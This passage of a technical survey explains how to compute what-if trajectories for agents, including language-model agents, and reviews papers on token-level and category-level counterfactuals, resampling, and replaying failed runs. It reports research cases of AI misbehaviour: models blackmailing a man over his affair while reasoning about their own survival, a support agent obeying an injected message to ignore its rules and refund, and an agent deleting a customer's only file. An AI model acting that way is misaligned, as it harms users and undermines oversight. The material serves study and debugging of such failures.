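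Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' effect between the clinician and the AI. This method from game theory averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. Adding the two agents' separate effects does not work, because the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95% across 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have prevented a failure. The Shapley shares were sensible, in that the clinician's share fell as the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations more often, and reached zero with complete trust.

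In the case above, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted these responses should get only the remaining 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

However, the split depends on the convention that when two changes work only together, the formula counts their joint effect as part of the environment's share. In the delivery example, the hybrid run fails, so the agents' effect is zero and the formula assigns the whole improvement to the environment, although the second robot's response was as necessary as the slow climb. The numbers also depend on an untestable assumption about the noise and on knowing every agent's policy. The clinician's policy is known in the simulation because the clinician is a program, but somebody would have to guess how a real clinician would have reacted.

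### Testing a what-if before showing it

The easiest test of a what-if generator is to run it with all the recorded actions and check that it returns the recorded episode. In the dinosaur game, this test gave an average error of 0.37 for the model that inferred the noise and 1.89 for the one that drew new noise. If the generator fails, some of the differences between a what-if and its recording are not due to the changed action. Passing does not guarantee that the what-ifs are correct. Those for the sepsis patient match the recording exactly until the actions diverge at step 2, and they are still wrong.

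The same recordings can show how far ahead a learned model is worth running. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on a world model for small drones, divides the model's error when it runs on its own predictions by its error when it gets the true state at every step. A ratio above 1 means that errors are accumulating. An engineer could end a what-if at the step where this ratio becomes too large.

Testing a model's predictions about changed actions requires data in which someone actually changed the actions, and which the model did not see in training. This is easy in a simulator, where an engineer can save the state and the random number generator, execute the other action and compare the result with the prediction. Gaggar and colleagues note that their measure needs such exact resets, which limits it to simulation. On a real ramp, an engineer can pick speeds at random for some climbs and compare the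 predicted slip rates with the observed ones. This tests only the interventional predictions, but it would expose many errors like the one about stopping treatment.

Randomised data also help against the winner's curse. Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a new policy on held-out cases where the original random decision matched the new policy's choice, with each case weighted according to how likely that decision was. This needs no model of what would have happened otherwise, but it becomes imprecise when there are many possible actions. Their refugee simulation suggests that any what-if search can also be tested by running it in an environment where no alternative is better than the recorded actions. The improvement it reports there shows how much to expect from errors alone.

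Finally, the explanation should report the step at which the what-if diverges from the recording and what it assumes after that. The manager could be told in a short note that the two runs separate at the foot of the ramp, that the what-if keeps the conditions on that ramp, that the second robot reacts according to its own policy, and that the logs contain only a few slow climbs with this kind of load. For the sepsis patient, the explanation would give the first step at which the what-if stops treatment and list the vital signs missing from the model. A doctor would then know to look up the patient's glucose at that step.

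## What-if trajectories for agents built on language models

The agents discussed so far choose from a short list of actions or set a number, such as a speed or a dose. An agent built on a language model writes text, which other software turns into actions, such as a web search or a refund. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A single action can therefore involve hundreds of random draws. The environment adds its own chance events, which now include tool failures, website changes and people's replies.

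### Replaying the sampler

If someone changes a word in a language model's answer and lets the model continue, the sampler makes new random draws, so the result is an interventional prediction. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, reuse the original draws instead. They sample with the Gumbel-max method, which uses one noise term per vocabulary token at each position, and save the random number generator's state at every position. To generate a what-if answer, the program edits the text, recomputes the probabilities and applies the original noise at each position.

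If the noise used to sample the agent's text was saved, it doesn't have to be inferred. The choice of causal model is also less of a problem than in the ramp example. A sampler that divided a line into intervals would produce the same probabilities but different what-ifs, but an engineer can look up which sampler was used. This identifies the causal model only for the agent's own draws, because the tools and people around it have no sampler code to look up. If the noise was not saved, or a person wrote the text, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* describes how to infer the noise from the words and use fresh noise for any position beyond the end of the original.

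Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the noise saved from the original run, the story repeated the original for more than a sentence, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. In a larger test with 4,000 edited answers from two models, reusing the saved noise also kept the texts closer to the originals than fresh noise did.

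In a literal sense, the captain's name caused the happy ending, because the program prints that ending when only the name changes. But the story also changed when Chatzi and colleagues renamed the ship or deleted the word "trusty". Finding out whether the model tends to give captains called Maeve happier endings requires comparing many stories rather than a single pair.

In one experiment, Llama 3 wrote the details of 114 fictional people, and the men and women had the same median income. A program then changed each person's sex but kept the noise the same. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. This difference was visible only when each person was compared with their own what-if version, because the original medians were equal.

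### When a position changes its role

The saved noise belongs to a position in the text, and an edit can change what the model decides at that position. Suppose a language model directs the warehouse robot and wrote "Take the ramp slowly." It chooses "slowly" 30% of the time and "fast" 70% of the time. The manager asks what it would have written about the north ramp:

| Position | Original | What-if |
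|---|---|---|
| 3 | ramp | north |
| 4 | slowly | ramp |
| 5 | full stop | slowly or fast? |

The noise that favoured "slowly" is at position 4, where the model now has to write "ramp". The model chooses the speed at position 5, using the noise that originally produced a full stop. If the full stop was almost certain, that noise is unrelated to the choice between slow and fast, so the what-if robot goes slowly in about 30% of such cases, as it would with fresh noise. If the manager's edit had left the number of tokens and the probabilities of the two speeds unchanged, the model would have written "slowly" every time.

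This resembles the influence problem, in which the what-if reaches states that the episode provides no evidence about. In both cases the program reuses its noise correctly but still returns the ordinary probabilities, and the reader can't tell this from the what-if.

The likeness fails in other respects. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so, as with the smoothed therapy data, the test of Kazemi and colleagues would detect influence everywhere. Some samplers remove unlikely tokens before drawing, which can make supports disjoint. More importantly, token-level noise from the original can influence the what-if when it is no longer relevant. Suppose an odd word had a 0.1% chance in the original and was drawn anyway. In the what-if, the text has diverged and the word has a 1% chance at the same position. By the formula for repeating an outcome, the Gumbel-max model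 repeats the word with a probability of at least 1000/1099, or 91%, even if the new sentence is about something else. This is the opposite of the influence problem, in which evidence from the original is lost.

Keeping the what-if close to the original doesn't solve this, because a single inserted word shifts every later position. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise from a student's essay and multiply it by an adjustable factor while a model writes an improved version, so that the student gets an example close to their own work. In their tests on summaries by school students, the method was better than three others at reaching the intended score, though one of the three stayed closer to the originals. Similarity is a sensible aim for a teaching example, but it isn't evidence of what the student would have written, and multiplying the noise by anything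 other than 1 changes the model's probabilities.

### Inferring noise for the meaning of an action

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that a what-if should preserve the meaning of an action rather than the tokens that expressed it. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the what-if, it meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise from the original episode favours "2" again, so the what-if shows a cautious agent acting recklessly.

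Their method adds a category Y, here cautious or courageous, that depends on both the action and the situation. It has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the category from the original situation s and the observed category.
2. Apply this noise to the category's probabilities in the new situation s′ to get a counterfactual category y′.
3. Choose an action a′ that fits the category, using P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′).

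Suppose an agent that meets a bear confronts it with probability 0.2, hides with probability 0.5 and runs with probability 0.3. Hiding and running are both cautious, so the agent is cautious with probability 0.8. With a lion instead of the bear, this probability falls to 0.6. If we use only two categories, cautious and not cautious, and assume counterfactual stability, an agent that was cautious with the bear would have been cautious with the lion with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

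| Option in the lion scene | Fresh noise | Token-level noise | Category-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climb a tree | 30% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 2. Face the lion | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| 3. Run | 30% | 5% | 37.5% |

The method needs many samples from the model but not its internal probabilities, so it also works when those are secret. Pona and colleagues prove that its predictions average out to the interventional ones. As with the ramp and the door, this doesn't show that the predictions are right about a particular episode.

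The paper compares the abstract method with token-level inference on three benchmarks. One of them, MACHIAVELLI, is a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games whose scenes carry labels such as "physical harm" and "deception". For these games the paper presents only examples. In one example, the agent had picked an option that led to physical harm. In the new scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the harmful options, while the token-level method raised the probability of the option with the same number as the original choice. Token-level noise is undefined if the new scene has more options than the old one.

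The other two benchmarks have numerical results. In the first, GPT2-XL completed 250 short biographies before and after a change to its internal workings that steers it from writing about men to writing about women. The category was the person's profession. In the second, GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 1B continued Reddit comments after the researchers had replaced the last token of the prompt, and the category was the comment's emotion. In a second version of each test, another language model invented the categories after reading sample texts. The table shows how often the most likely category differed from the original one, and how often the original category became more likely than it would be with fresh noise.

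| Test | Category changed: abstract | Category changed: token-level | Original more likely: abstract | Original more likely: token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | 4% | 40% | 98% | 59% |
| Biographies, invented categories | 12% | 38% | 98% | 73% |
| Comments, emotion, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% | 96% | 68% |
| Comments, emotion, Llama | 5% | 37% | 97% | 67% |
| Comments, invented categories, GPT2-XL | 27% | 54% | 87% | 48% |
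| Comments, invented categories, Llama | 41% | 67% | 75% | 47% |

Pona and colleagues also measured how similar several what-ifs of the same original were to one another. The abstract method produced the more similar set in 72% to 82% of cases.

### What the choice of categories assumes

A method scores well on these measures if it preserves the category, which is the abstract method's goal, but a good score doesn't show that the category should have stayed the same. Earlier work had found that steering a model from men to women also changes the professions in its biographies. Pona and colleagues treat this as a side effect to remove, but someone checking the model for bias needs to see it. If the researcher makes profession the category, a journalist usually remains a journalist in the what-if, which hides the bias. Making income the category would hide the finding of Chatzi and colleagues'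 income comparison in the same way.

The choice of categories can also reverse an answer. Suppose the researcher sorts the actions in the bear example by whether the agent stays put or moves. Facing the bear and hiding both count as staying, with a total probability of 0.7. In the second scene, the only way to stay is to face the lion, which has a probability of 0.4. An agent that stayed put with the bear would then have faced the lion with probability 0.4/0.7, or 57%. The same recorded action makes facing the lion less likely under one set of categories and more likely under the other, and nothing in the game determines which set is right.

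Within a category, the what-if is interventional because the method no longer distinguishes an agent that hid from one that ran. It therefore predicts what cautious agents do in general. Finer categories would keep more of the episode but are harder to match between situations. The sorting also introduces errors. The program that recognises emotions has an F1 score of only 0.63 out of 1, where F1 is a combined measure of missed and false detections.

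It is also unclear what category-level noise represents. If the program had saved its random numbers, replaying them would show what this software would have written about the lion, and that might well be "2". The abstract method is designed to override this answer. It assumes that whatever made the agent cautious once would have made it cautious again, as a temperament would in a person. That seems reasonable when the language model simulates a person, but when the software itself is the subject, the caution may have been a chance draw with no bearing on the next scene.

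### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Other methods rerun the model many times from a chosen point instead of reusing the noise. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) do this to find which sentences matter in a model's written reasoning. They took ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they had the model continue the solution 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. They excluded continuations that began by paraphrasing the original sentence, since a paraphrase reveals little about its importance. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out calculations.

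One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses this sentence because the sentence's benefit comes later.

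Bogdan and colleagues call their measure "counterfactual importance", but in the terms used here it is interventional, because it keeps the text up to the chosen sentence and makes all later draws anew. Both sides of the comparison use new draws, so the measure avoids the mistake of comparing a recorded run with an average.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use resampling to study models' decisions. In their main scenario, models threaten to reveal a man's affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences about their own survival. The researchers tested whether these sentences lead to the blackmail by removing them. A model can bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed away. Sentences about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail.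 Sentences that planned the threat had more influence on that choice.

They also found that the source of a replacement matters. Sentences people wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, as did sentences from other models. Replacements that the model produced at that point in the text had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A what-if that inserts text from another source can therefore make a decision look more fixed than it is, because the model ignores or corrects the insertion.

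### Replaying failed agents

Developers want to know which step made an agent fail. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The paper's program keeps the actions before a chosen step, reruns the agent from that step many times, and measures how often the refund still happens.

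Suppose the agent decides to refund in 30% of new runs. Redoing the decision then lowers the refund rate from 100% in the recorded run to 30%. Redoing the harmless lookup lowers it just as much, because the agent then also redoes the later decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a redo still makes a reliable difference, which here is the decision.

The lookup seems important only because the program compares a recorded failure with an average over new runs, as in the ramp comparison that made slow driving seem better by 88. If the program also reran the agent with the lookup kept as recorded, the refund rate would be 30% in both cases and the lookup's effect would be zero. Shah's rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which need not be the step that did most to cause it. If the agent abandoned one refund in ten when calling the tool, with enough reruns the rule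 would select the call instead of the decision. For failures that require two wrong steps together, Shah uses Shapley values. In an artificial example where two steps together had an effect of 0.91, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction turns failure into success. A language model given the right answer proposes a correction for each step in turn, and the program reruns the steps that follow. They used this "counterfactual replay", together with deliberately inserted errors, to label more than 2,000 failed runs. The algorithm tests each correction only once, so chance can produce a false label if the later steps are sampled again. For example, if a rerun would succeed 20% of the time without any correction, the probability that at least one of the first five steps would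 be labeled decisive by chance alone is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) also change one step at a time, and turn failed runs into minimal repairs.

All of these methods assume that the program can return to the chosen step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They saved and restored 24 states, and a comparison of the saved data found no differences. The restored runs still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position of the random number generator. When they restored that too, all 24 matched.

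Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and agreed perfectly. The final results would not have revealed it either, since the script retried every failed call until it succeeded.

An exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and the text differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. When they regenerated the hosted model's calls, 52 of 56 had already diverged from the original trajectory, so only about one call per episode can be compared with the original. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. A program can undo a refund in a copy of a database, but it can't show how the customer would have answered a different email.

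### Which answer the question needs

| Method | What it keeps | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatzi and colleagues | Earlier text and the sampler's noise | Counterfactual for the sampler |
| Pona and colleagues | The category of the action | Counterfactual for the category, interventional within it |
| Bogdan and colleagues; Macar and colleagues | Text before the chosen sentence | Interventional |
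| Shah; Zhang and colleagues | Actions before the chosen step | Interventional |
| Pakhomov and Nijkamp, with the generator restored | The environment's state and its chance events | Counterfactual for the environment |

Interventional answers are usually the right ones for a developer, because a repair has to work in future runs, where the model will sample new outputs and different tools will fail. They also suit the question of whether talk of survival leads to blackmail, because that question is about a tendency of the model.

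Suppose an agent deleted a customer's only copy of a file after a backup tool had stopped responding for 40 seconds, and the company has since told the agent to wait and try again. The developer should test the new instruction on outages of many lengths. But the customer is asking about one run, so the test for the customer should use the same 40-second outage, which the instruction would not have changed. The sampling noise for the agent's later messages can be drawn afresh, because the new instruction changes the text from the start and the old noise no longer lines up with the same decisions. If the agent saves the file in 60 out of 100 such runs, the instruction would have had about a 60% chance of saving it in that outage.
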